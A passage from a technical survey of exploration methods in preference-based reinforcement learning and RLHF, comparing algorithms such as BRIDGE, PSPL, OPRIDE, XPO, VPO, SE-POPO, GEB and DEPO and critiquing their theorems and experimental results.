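One maze run shows how QPA can get stuck. After the same four answers, QPA's and PB²'s reward models both favoured the upper left of the maze, which did not lead to the best rewards. QPA's policy went there, so its buffer soon contained little else, and each new answer only compared behaviours within the upper left. The policy was still there after 20 queries. One of PB²'s exploring policies had found a better route by the twelfth query. Comparing that route with the other policies' behaviour corrected the reward model they all shared, and by the sixteenth query all three policies were following the better route.

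This happens only if the reward model overrates a mediocre region and the current policy rarely takes the route out to a better one. If one trajectory in 1,000 takes that route, a buffer of 10 trajectories has a 1% chance of containing an example. Soft actor-critic rewards variety, but this raises the odds only if random variation in single actions can add up to the whole route.

A small buffer also discards some behavior before the judge can see it. In Hu and colleagues' walker and cheetah tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and QPA collects feedback every 20,000 steps, so the buffer keeps only the last 10 of the 20 episodes between sessions. A lucky discovery in one of the first 10 is lost. The ten queries in each session then show the judge at most a tenth of what is still in the buffer. A larger buffer would keep the discovery available, though a random draw would still be unlikely to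 pick it.

Forgetting does little harm in locomotion, because almost any pair of recent clips can show a slightly faster stride, and the policy can improve through many such small gains. In a maze, the agent may have to leave a region with high predicted reward before it finds anything better. PB²'s ablations suggest that the variety of the policies can matter more than how recent the clips are, because PB² remained competitive in some locomotion tasks when its queries no longer had to come from recent behaviour.

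## Exploring within limits set by offline data

A buffer of recent trajectories changes with the policy, even when the policy gets stuck, whereas recorded data can set a limit before the learner starts. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) take the second approach in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, uses expert demonstrations to work out which policies the expert could plausibly have been following, then uses preferences to choose among them. They have robots and health care in mind, where a learner starting from nothing could do damage before it learns much.

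### Building the set of policies

BRIDGE starts with n recordings of an expert, without rewards or preferences. It fits a dynamics model to them, along with a cloned policy π_BC, which makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Neither is exact, so BRIDGE keeps every policy within a radius R of the cloned one:

Π_off = { π : D(π, π_BC) ≤ R }

D is the Hellinger distance between the trajectories that the two policies produce in the dynamics model. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If each policy always takes the same action in a given state, D² is the probability that an episode reaches a state where the two policies act differently. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows policies that act differently from the cloned policy in up to 25% of episodes, and a radius of 0.1 lowers that limit to 1%.

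The radius is

R = α/√n + (β/√n) · (1 + √(H · (1 + 2α/(p_min · √n))))

where H is the number of steps in an episode, and α and β grow with the number of states and actions. (β also grows very slowly with n.) p_min is the lowest probability, at any step, of any state and action that the expert ever visits. The first term covers errors in the cloned policy and the second covers errors in the dynamics model. Macuglia and colleagues prove that the set contains the expert's policy with whatever probability the designer specified when setting α and β. Since R shrinks roughly like 1/√n, ten times as many demonstrations cut the permitted share of departing episodes to about a tenth.

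The constants are very large, however. For a 4-by-4 grid with five actions, 10-step episodes and 90% confidence, the formula gives a radius of more than 40 with 1,000 demonstrations. Since D cannot exceed 1, the set would exclude no policy until there were at least 1.8 million demonstrations. The experiments must have used a much smaller radius, which the theorem does not cover.

### Choosing a pair from the set

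In each round, BRIDGE first drops any policy that another policy in the set beats by more than the remaining uncertainty could explain. This leaves a smaller set Π_t, which resembles the confidence set around the main agent in Xiong and colleagues' algorithm. But BRIDGE has no main agent, and both of its policies explore. It picks the pair that solves

maximise over π₁, π₂ in Π_t: c_t · (uncertainty norm of φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)) + b(π₁) + b(π₂)

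The uncertainty norm is the covariance-based one from that algorithm, φ(π) is a policy's average features, and c_t is a confidence multiplier. The term b(π) measures uncertainty about the environment by summing, over the steps of an episode, a quantity that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the demonstrations and earlier rounds have recorded that step's state and action. BRIDGE therefore prefers pairs of policies that differ in ways the judge has rarely compared and that visit rarely recorded states. The judge compares one trajectory from each policy.

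### What demonstrations save in queries

The bound on regret over T rounds is

Regret(T) ≤ Õ( √T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · p_min) )

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The demonstrations help because policies in the set behave alike, so their average features differ by an amount of order 1/√n.

If we consider only the first term and ignore the hidden factors, reducing the average regret per round to 0.1 takes about 650 queries with one demonstration, 360 with 10, 130 with 50 and none with 100. With 100 demonstrations, every policy in the set is already within about 0.1 of the expert, so imitation alone is enough. When queries greatly outnumber demonstrations, the saving is only logarithmic. Preferences and demonstrations therefore complement each other mainly between these extremes.

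The full theorem in the appendix is weaker than this summary. It includes a term of order √T/n^(1/4), and reducing that term tenfold requires 10,000 times as many demonstrations.

### What the BRIDGE experiments tested

Macuglia and colleagues measured how many candidate policies survived the filter in the grid task. They also corrupted some demonstrations by replacing actions with random ones.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
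|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean data, a hundredfold increase in demonstrations shrank the set about twelvefold. With 20% random actions, even 1,000 demonstrations excluded hardly anything.

They then compared BRIDGE with the cloned policy alone and with an online preference learner that had no demonstrations. The tasks were the grid, a five-state problem and two simulated robots, with 2 to 30 demonstrations each. The true reward determined the preferences. BRIDGE had the lowest cumulative regret in all four tasks.

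These comparisons mostly test the effect of the limit rather than the rule for choosing pairs. In the grid task, fewer than 50 of 500,000 sampled policies passed the filter with 10 demonstrations. BRIDGE searched only those, while the baseline also searched enough random policies to make 1,000. (The table has 99.9% passing, so the two experiments must have used different radii or candidates.) For the robots, BRIDGE compared the policy with the highest estimated reward against a random one from the set. Picking the most uncertain pair worked slightly less well.

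On a simulated robot arm, BRIDGE performed much like the baseline when the radius was wide. A very narrow radius excluded the near-optimal policies, so some regret remained no matter how many queries BRIDGE made.

### Starting from preferences that may be wrong

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, start from old preferences instead of demonstrations. Their dataset may be biased, and the person who labelled it may have known little about the true reward or chosen carelessly. Their algorithm, PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning), turns the dataset into a posterior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions and dynamics. Each round has four steps:

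1. Draw two reward functions and two dynamics models from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for each reward function and its dynamics model.
3. Run each policy once and ask which trajectory is better.
4. Update the posterior.

The two policies tend to differ where the data leave the best behaviour uncertain. If the posterior gives policy A a 90% chance of being best and policy B a 10% chance, PSPL compares A with B in 18% of rounds and runs the same policy twice in the rest. PSPL needs no separate limit on exploration because it rarely selects implausible policies.

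PSPL aims for a low simple regret, which is the shortfall of the final policy only, so poor behaviour along the way costs nothing. The main theorem bounds this after K rounds by a quantity of order

√(δ₂ · S²AH³ / K)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ₂ limits the chance that the old data point to the wrong policy. According to the theorem, δ₂ falls exponentially with the number of old comparisons.

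The proof of PSPL's bound has two serious problems. It gets the 1/√K rate by assuming that every episode visits each state and action more times than the episode has steps, which is impossible. It gets the exponential fall in δ₂ by treating each state on the best policy's path as appearing in nearly every winning trajectory, which need not be true of a biased dataset. The bound is therefore poor evidence that PSPL can correct bad data quickly.

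Agnihotri and colleagues tested an approximate version of PSPL on two small control problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, starting from 1,000 old comparisons. It had lower regret than two earlier methods, one of which also started from the old data. Larger datasets and more competent raters lowered its regret further. It still had lower regret than the other methods when given the wrong value for the rater's competence.

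### Exploring without leaving the dataset

The learner in *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) never acts in the environment. It starts with a large dataset of unlabelled trajectories and a budget of about ten queries. Both clips in every query come from the dataset. After the last answer, the learner labels the whole dataset with the learned reward and trains a policy on it.

To choose a query, OPRIDE trains several reward models on the answers so far and a value function for each. It then picks the two trajectories that solve

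maximise over τ₁, τ₂ in the dataset: | (Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂)) |

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are two of the value functions. Suppose Vᵢ gives the trajectories values of 10 and 4, while Vⱼ gives them 6 and 8. The score is |4 − (−4)| = 8, and the answer will favour one value function over the other because they predict different winners. If Vⱼ gave 7 and 1 instead, the score would be zero, since both would predict the same winner by the same margin. Using values instead of rewards is meant to avoid spending queries on details of the reward that do not affect which policy is best.

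To avoid overrating behaviour when it trains the final policy, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where the value functions differ most, so uncertain future rewards count for less.

The theorem bounds the final policy's shortfall by

O( √(C · log(N|Q||Π|) / (N(1 − γ)²)) + √(κd · log(K|ΔR|) / (K(1 − γ))) )

The first term is the error from the dataset of N trajectories. C is large when the dataset covers the best policy poorly, and γ is the discount factor. The second term is the error from having only K preferences, where d measures the complexity of the possible reward functions and κ depends on the shape of the preference curve. |Q|, |Π| and |ΔR| are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and reward differences. More queries reduce only the second term. The theorem applies to a different algorithm, which chooses two policies and samples a new trajectory from each, so it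 does not directly justify choosing pairs from a dataset.

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 67.3 over ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, compared with 57.0 for the best alternative. (The published average is 65.3, but the ten listed scores average 67.3.) On six AntMaze navigation tasks, it averaged 56.8 against 52.8.

An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks isolates the effect of query choice, because all three versions trained the final policy in the same way. The average score was 58.1 with random queries, 56.8 with queries chosen by disagreement, and 83.5 with OPRIDE's queries. About two thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random queries came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping. The ablation is much better evidence for deliberate selection than the BRIDGE experiments are.

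Part of the performance comes from the dataset alone. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero, the same kind of offline training still scored 57.5 at pushing an object, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE. At sweeping, it scored only 29.0, compared with 78.5 for OPRIDE.

### When the data leave out the best behaviour

Suppose an expert always takes the long corridor through a maze, although a shortcut branches off at the first junction. A policy that takes the shortcut differs from the expert's in every episode, so its distance from the expert's policy is 1, and BRIDGE excludes it at any radius below 1. Preferences cannot reveal this mistake, because BRIDGE only compares policies within the radius.

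More demonstrations would only narrow the set further around the corridor. Random errors in the demonstrations left the set wide, but a consistent bad habit does not look like random error. BRIDGE's theorem avoids this problem by assuming the expert's policy is the best one.

OPRIDE also cannot include the shortcut in a query if no trajectory in the dataset takes it. The final training stage can join parts of different trajectories into a new route, but the data contain no information about a passage that no trajectory enters. In the Meta-World experiments, about 5% of the dataset came from scripted policies with added noise, and Yang and colleagues do not report a test with those trajectories removed.

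PSPL is the only one of the three that can recover, because its posterior never completely rules out a reward function. Agnihotri and colleagues argue in a separate lemma that it visits every reachable state and action infinitely often as the number of rounds grows. If the learner stopped trying some action, it could still draw from its posterior a reward high enough to make that action worth trying again.

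The lemma gives no estimate of how long this takes. If the shortcut never appeared in the old comparisons, its reward is still nearly as uncertain as it was at the start, and a favourable draw should come fairly soon. Misleading comparisons are harder to overcome. If the posterior is a normal distribution and the shortcut needs a reward three standard deviations above its estimate, about one draw in 740 is high enough. At five standard deviations, it is one in 3.5 million. The experiments varied the size of the dataset and the competence of the rater, but did not test a dataset that lacked the best behaviour.

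Recovery also conflicts with the safety BRIDGE is meant to provide. A learner that keeps revisiting every reachable state and action will eventually find the shortcut, but on a real robot it will also keep repeating the dangerous actions.

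## Adding an exploration bonus to the training objective

PSPL explores because the reward functions sampled from its posterior sometimes overrate a neglected action. Nobody can compute such a posterior for a large language model, but training the policy to be optimistic has a similar effect. In May 2024, three groups proposed doing this by adding an exploration bonus to the DPO loss. The same policy then learns from the answers and writes the unfamiliar responses, so the designer doesn't have to search for an enhancer.

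### One extra term in the loss

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) changes one line of online DPO. In each round of its algorithm, XPO, the current policy generates one response to a prompt and the reference policy generates another, ã. A judge picks the better one, XPO adds the pair to the data, and the next policy trains on every pair so far.

Let σ be the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns a reward gap into a win probability, and let r_π(a) be DPO's implied reward, η · log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)). If a⁺ is the preferred response in a pair and a⁻ the rejected one, the two losses are

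DPO: L(π) = −Σ log σ( r_π(a⁺) − r_π(a⁻) )

XPO: L(π) + α · Σ log π(ã | x)

where α is positive and the second sum runs over the reference policy's responses from all rounds. Training minimises the loss, so the plus sign penalises a policy for giving those familiar responses a high probability. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses must gain what these lose.

This counts as optimism because, among policies that fit the judges' answers about equally well, XPO favours the one that implies the highest achievable value. In the formula behind DPO, a response's reward is its implied reward plus C, the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective for that prompt. For ã, the true reward and the reference probability are fixed, so lowering log π(ã | x) raises C. If the implied value is accurate, the policy is already good. Otherwise the policy generates the responses whose rewards it overestimates,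 the judge rejects them, and the DPO term corrects the error.

In the earlier example with two possible answers, the reference policy gives the ordinary answer 999 times in 1,000 and the odd one once. If no pair has included the odd answer yet, the DPO loss is the same whatever probability the policy gives it. The bonus favours raising that probability. With η = 0.1, a policy that has moved to 50–50 gives the odd answer an implied reward 0.1 · log 999, or 0.69, above the ordinary answer's. If the judge then rejects the odd answer, that pair adds 1.10 to the loss, compared with 0.69 under the reference policy. With α = 0.1, the bonus for moving to 50–50 is only 0.07 per round, so the extra loss of 0.41 from one rejection offsets about six rounds of the bonus.

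### What passive exploration can miss

Suppose the current policy gives a good response once in 10,000 attempts. Passive exploration needs 10,000 samples on average, or about 5,000 comparisons of two samples each, before a query includes that response. Even after 10,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that it has not appeared. Yet if its reward is 1 higher than every other response's and η = 0.1, the optimal policy would give it 69% of the time.

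Xie and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. For any η below about 0.087, they prove that there is a problem with just two responses, and a reference policy for it, on which online DPO can fail for a very long time. With constant probability, every policy it produces in the first

½ · exp(1/(8η))

rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8. That is only 6 rounds at η = 0.05, but 259 at η = 0.02 and 134,000 at η = 0.01. Values this small are realistic. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences, found 0.01 to 0.02 best, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* notes.

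The bound describes a worst case with only two responses, so learning about one kind of answer cannot make a related kind more likely, whereas language models generalise all the time. The bound is also consistent with the later proof that greedy sampling has logarithmic regret, because a bound can grow slowly with the number of rounds and still contain a factor that is exponential in 1/η.

XPO's own guarantee avoids that factor. It comes within ε of the optimal policy after a number of rounds of order

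(V + R)² · e^(4R) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

ignoring logarithms of the number of rounds. R is the largest possible reward, V limits how large the implied rewards can be, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C_cov measures coverage under the best possible data distribution instead of the reference policy. For two responses, a 50–50 distribution gives C_cov of at most 2, even if the reference policy gives one of them once in 10,000 attempts.

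Xie and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. Their theorem assumes Bradley–Terry judges, a set of candidates that includes the optimal policy, and training that finds the exact minimum of the loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, and they expect the minimum to become harder to find as η shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

### VPO and SELM

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the reward model and reaches nearly the same loss as XPO. Its method, VPO, fits the reward to the judges' answers but subtracts from the fitting loss α times the best value any policy could achieve under that reward. Adding 5 to every reward changes no comparison but raises the best achievable value by 5, so without a constraint the fit could inflate the rewards without limit. VPO prevents this by requiring the rewards to average zero over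 the responses of a fixed calibration policy. After the usual DPO substitution, the bonus becomes the average log-probability of the calibration policy's responses, which is XPO's term if the calibration policy is the reference policy.

VPO differs in what it shows the judge, because both responses come from the current policy. Its guarantee assumes a linear reward whose weights have length at most B, and bounds the regret over T rounds by

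exp(2B + B/η) · √(κdT)

up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and κ is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the calibration policy to its probability under the reference policy. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, the exponential is already about 163,000.

VPO's measured gains over iterative DPO were small. Mei and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-SFT for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with PairRM, a small ranking model, as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, VPO's length-controlled win rates after the three rounds were 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2%, compared with 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2% for iterative DPO, so VPO led only after the first round. VPO finished slightly ahead on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, with 7.61 against 7.46.

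The third proposal is SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) derive the same bonus by searching for a reward function with a high maximum relative to the reference policy's responses. They use the gradient to show that the bonus lowers the probability of the policy's own responses, most strongly those with a low implied reward, which leaves more probability for responses that might be good.

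The practical version of SELM explores less than the derivation suggests. In each round, the model writes one new response per prompt. PairRM ranks it against the two responses already in UltraFeedback, and SELM trains on the best and worst of the three. The trained model then becomes the reference policy for the next round.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 gains over their starting models of 16.2 percentage points for Zephyr-7B-SFT and 11.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Iterative DPO without a bonus gained 14.2 points from the same Zephyr model, according to results that Mei and colleagues took from the SELM paper. The bonus therefore seems to account for about 2 of the 16 points.

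### When every comparison has the same winner

XPO's bound contains e^(4R), so it is too loose to be useful when rewards can differ widely. Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* shows that an algorithm can avoid this dependence by changing which responses it compares.

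The cause is that the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at large reward gaps. Its slope at a gap of B is γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)), the constant in Xiong and colleagues' bound for the two-policy algorithm. That bound includes a factor of 1/γ², which is about 26 for B = 1 and 22,600 for B = 5. The judge picks the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 98.2% when it is 4, so telling these gaps apart requires detecting a difference of about one percentage point.

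Drawing the second response from a weak reference policy makes this problem worse, because a mediocre response and an excellent one will both beat it nearly every time. The proposed algorithm, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the second policy. Its bonus is the average probability that the policy's response beats the second policy's response, so once that probability is close to 1, raising the estimated reward further adds little to the bonus. SE-POPO also replaces the second policy in stages. A policy that learns to beat even a poor opponent reliably must be better by some constant amount of reward, and it becomes the opponent for the next stage. After about R stages, the opponent is strong enough for a win or a loss to be informative.

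The theorem puts the number of comparisons at order

d · R⁷ · log|ℛ| / ε²

where R is now the width of the reward range and |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. It assumes that one of those functions is correct, that preference probabilities are linear in known features of the pair, and that the optimal policy has a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy. η must also shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds per stage.

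At a range of R = 5, R⁷ is 78,125, while XPO's e^(4R) is about 485 million. But the older two-policy bound has a smaller factor, 1/γ², of 22,600, so R⁷ improves on that bound only at wider ranges. At a range of 10, R⁷ is 10 million and 1/γ² is 485 million.

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge. Computing the full bonus was too slow because it requires fresh samples from the policy at every training step. The implementation therefore keeps only the part that lowers the probability of the second policy's responses.

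| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Win rate on held-out prompts, training judge | Average reward on AlpacaEval prompts | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.1% | 72.4% | −0.02 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 38.2% | 73.0% | 0.60 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 40.1% | 73.3% | 0.61 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO gains 4 points over DPO on the public benchmark but less than 1 point on held-out prompts. The paper treats the held-out test as more relevant because in practice the same people would normally supply the training labels and judge the result. Both bonuses also made responses slightly longer, which is predictable because the easiest way to make a short, familiar response less likely is to write something longer.

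Another experiment in the paper left the bonus out and varied only the source of the second response. Iterative DPO ended with an average reward of −0.02 on the AlpacaEval prompts when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the starting model. (The published table swaps these two numbers, contradicting both the text and the main results.) Changing the source of the second response therefore affected the reward about four times as much as adding the bonus, which raised it by 0.6.

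### Comparisons that test the wrong difference

That ablation suggests drawing both responses from the current policy, as VPO does. But Xie and colleagues had warned that doing so can stop XPO from exploring when η is small, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves that VPO can fail in the same way.

The proof uses three responses, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a true reward of 0. The reference policy produces each equally often, so the good response is easy to find at first, but there is a 4/9 chance that the first query misses it. VPO measures optimism as improvement over the calibration policy, which gives the good response more than half of the time. The most optimistic reward function that fits the answers therefore gives the good response the lowest reward allowed and one of the poor responses the highest. VPO's next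 policy almost never produces the good response, so the judge repeatedly compares the two poor ones. Those answers show which of the two is better, but the bonus came from uncertainty about how they compare with the good one.

If rewards are known to lie between 0 and r_max, and r_max is at least 3η, the theorem shows that VPO has a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the optimum for ½ · exp(r_max/η) rounds, however strong the bonus is. With r_max = 1 and η = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds, and the good response is rare here because of the bonus itself.

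XPO compares the current policy with a fixed reference policy, which creates the problem that SE-POPO was designed to fix. In the second example, the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible response, and one of the two remaining responses is better than the other by 2. Both beat the terrible response every time, so the learner cannot tell which of the two is better. The lower bound from this example is much weaker than the first because it guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, with probability 1/64.

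The repair is to compare the current policy with the one from the previous round. The previous policy also takes over as the baseline for measuring optimism, so each query tests the difference that the bonus exaggerated. The resulting regret is of order

T^((η+1)/(η+2))

times a polynomial in the reward range and the number of possible responses. At η = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, close to the usual square root, and at η = 1 it is 0.67. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry judges and a reference policy that does not strongly favour responses people clearly dislike, though it tolerates some mismatch when η is small.

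The bound is polynomial in the number of possible responses, so it gives no useful guarantee for a language model, which can write an astronomical number of them. It also covers only a single prompt, and the paper has no language-model experiments. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extends optimistic exploration to penalties other than the KL divergence. It fits the reward estimate first and then adds an uncertainty bonus, instead of building optimism into the fit.

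### Does the bonus push in the right direction?

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* questions whether these bonuses encourage exploration. It argues that the bonus includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and that this penalty pulls the trained policy back towards responses the reference policy already favours.

The paper proves that, with the usual KL penalty, adding the best achievable value to the reward fit has no effect on the final policy, because training can collect the whole bonus by raising every reward equally. This is the loophole that Mei and colleagues closed. With other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. For example, if the penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π₀) over the reference policy's responses. This is XPO's term with the wrong sign,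 and it is highest when the policy equals the reference policy.

The KL result does not apply to the losses that XPO, VPO and SELM train with. VPO fixes the average reward, and SELM subtracts the reward of a reference response, so raising all rewards together cannot lower either loss. The paper acknowledges that the practical versions work and shows they are special cases of its own formula. Its criticism therefore applies most to anyone who wants to combine the same bonus with a different penalty.

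The gradient of the proposed general exploratory bonus (GEB) must favour raising a response's probability more strongly the rarer that response is under the reference policy. The main theorem shows that many simple functions of the policy's probability meet this condition for the KL divergence and a family of related penalties. One such function subtracts the probability of each reference response. However, the theorem gives no bound on regret or on the number of comparisons, so it does not show that exploration with the bonus is efficient.

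The experiments again ran for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model under a KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The best version of GEB beats DPO by 2.6 points on one model and 1.9 on the other. The three older bonuses beat DPO in only three of six comparisons. SELM and XPO use the same bonus formula, yet XPO leads by 2 points on Mistral and SELM leads by nearly 2 on Llama. Either small implementation details matter as much as the bonus, or results vary by about 2 points from run to run, which would make GEB's lead uncertain too. On AlpacaEval 2, the three versions of GEB scored 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9%, compared with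 25.7% for DPO.

A test on mathematics is more persuasive because it was designed to make good responses rare. The researchers took 17,000 problems and removed about 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using a program to check the answers. The score was the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, DPO scored 57.8% and the three GEB versions scored 64.6% to 65.8%. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, DPO scored 23.2% and GEB 28.2% to 29.5%. The lower bound for passive exploration predicts this pattern, in which a bonus helps most where the starting model seldom finds the right answer. On ordinary chat prompts, however, GEB hardly changed the variety of responses. Distinct four-word sequences made up 84.2% of the total for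 DPO and at most 84.5% for GEB.

### Making the bonus depend on past answers

All of these bonuses measure novelty by what some policy tends to write. GEB would still treat a rare kind of joke as unexplored even if judges had already compared it a thousand times. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) return to keeping a record of past comparisons, as the two-policy algorithm did.

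Their method, DEPO, turns each response into 512 numbers by averaging the last-layer activations of the frozen starting model and projecting them at random. It adds the difference between each judged pair to a covariance matrix V, as Xiong and colleagues did. The bonus is then SE-POPO's with an uncertainty term inside the curve:

average of σ( r_π(a) − r_π(ã) + b(a, ã) )

Here a comes from the policy in training and ã from the second policy. The term b is a confidence multiplier times the uncertainty norm of the pair's feature difference. In the earlier example with 99 comparisons of bulleted lists and none of jokes, b is ten times as large for a pair that differs in the joke as for one that differs in the list.

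The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry judges, a finite set of candidate reward functions and a reward that is linear in known features. It bounds regret measured in win probability. The part that depends on exploration is of order e^(O(B)) · d√T, where B is again the largest allowed length of the weights, so the exponential cost of a wide reward range is back. If every round's comparisons also cover each direction in feature space by at least some amount c, this part becomes

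e^(O(B)) · √d · ( √(T/c) + 1/c² )

The second bound can't be an improvement under Zhang, Tang and colleagues' own assumptions, although they present it as one. They limit feature differences to length 1, so the coverage over all d directions adds up to at most 1, and c is at most 1/d. The bound √d · √(T/c) equals d√T when c is 1/d, and is larger for any smaller c.

The practical version also depends much less on past answers. To avoid slow sampling, it computes the bonus only on pairs that judges have already compared. For those pairs, b does not depend on the policy being trained, so it affects training only by shifting the point at which the slope of σ is calculated. The multiplier is set so that b is typically 0.02, which changes the slope by at most about 2%. The printed formula also raises the probability of the second policy's responses, whereas SE-POPO lowers it, but this may be a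 misprint.

DEPO nevertheless did best in its experiments, which used the same set-up as SE-POPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored 41.6%, compared with 40.1% for SE-POPO's bonus, 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. On held-out prompts, its win rate was 74.1% and DPO's was 72.5%. The baseline scores are almost identical to those in the SE-POPO paper, so the two sets of results are probably not independent evidence for XPO or SE-POPO. In a separate test on programming problems, preferences depended on how many test cases each program passed. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and 18.8% of the medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO.

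These gains are hard to attribute to the record of past comparisons, because b can change the training so little. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that DEPO's comparisons were spread more evenly over the feature space, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum against 73% for DPO, but they did not run DEPO with b set to zero. Their test of the bonus's overall strength also gave a puzzling result. With the bonus at a tenth of its usual weight, the average reward on held-out prompts was −3.89, well below the −2.36 for DPO, which has no bonus.

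## Asking about the pairs on which a reward ensemble disagrees

DEPO's uncertainty term could hardly affect training because it covered only pairs that judges had already compared. An uncertainty estimate can do more when it helps choose which pairs to compare. The Google DeepMind system in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way and has no exploration bonus. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the judge compares the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000.

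### A point estimate and 100 alternatives

The reward model starts as a copy of the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Its word-prediction layer is removed, so the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small network on top, called a head, turns the embedding into a reward. The main head gives the point estimate, the model's single best guess and the only reward used to train the policy.

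Next to it sit 100 ensemble members. Member k predicts

rₖ(x, a) = priorₖ(x, a) + learnedₖ(x, a)

Both parts are small networks that start with random weights. Training leaves the prior network fixed and adjusts the learned network so that the sum fits the judge's answers. Researchers call this kind of model an epistemic neural network, because changing k shows how much a prediction depends on things the data don't determine. The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

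The fixed priors keep the members different where labels are scarce. Suppose the answers so far show that responses with a worked example beat those without one by a reward gap of 1. If two members' priors give gaps of 0.6 and −0.4, training will move their learned networks to 0.4 and 1.4, so both members will predict 1. Now suppose the priors give gaps of 0.9 and −0.8 for a pair unlike any that a judge has seen. The learned networks have not been trained to offset these gaps. If both extrapolate to about 0.2, the members predict about 1.1 and −0.6 and disagree about which response is better.

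Without priors, both members would have predicted 0.2, so the ensemble would have looked certain. The members of an ordinary ensemble start from different random weights, but training on the same answers can still leave them too similar, as in Driss and colleagues' ensemble.

The priors can't make the members disagree about a difference between responses that the embedding leaves out. All 100 members take the same embedding as input, so if two responses have identical embeddings, each member gives both the same reward. Only the point estimate's training changes the network that produces the embedding. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model as future work.

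### Which of 120 pairs to send

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the probability that the first response wins. The algorithm sends the judge the pair whose 100 probabilities have the highest variance.

Here is an example with three members and two pairs:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the first response wins | 48%, 50%, 52% | 95%, 90%, 40% |
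| Average prediction | 50% | 75% |
| Variance between members | 0.0003 | 0.062 |
| Average of p(1 − p), the judge's own randomness | 0.250 | 0.126 |

The members agree that pair A is close to a tie, so the judge's answer will be nearly random. A rule that looked for the most even average would still choose A. If the three members start out equally plausible, an answer about A provides less than 0.001 bits of information about which member is right, compared with 0.24 bits for B. If the judge picks the second response in pair B, the third member's plausibility rises from 33% to 80%.

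The last two rows add up to the total variance of the answer, apart from rounding. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same split and treats the variance between members as the epistemic part.

The rule measures disagreement about which response will be preferred, not about the rewards. If three members predict reward gaps of 3, 5 and 7, all give the first response at least a 95% chance of winning, and the variance of those probabilities is only 0.0004. Gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 are closer together, but the variance is 0.01, more than 20 times as high. This is sensible because one comparison could hardly distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 7.

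Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement also adapts to past answers. As judges compare more pairs that differ in some trait, the members' predictions about that trait converge, and the rule starts selecting pairs that differ in other traits. Ranking pairs by reward can keep testing the same trait.

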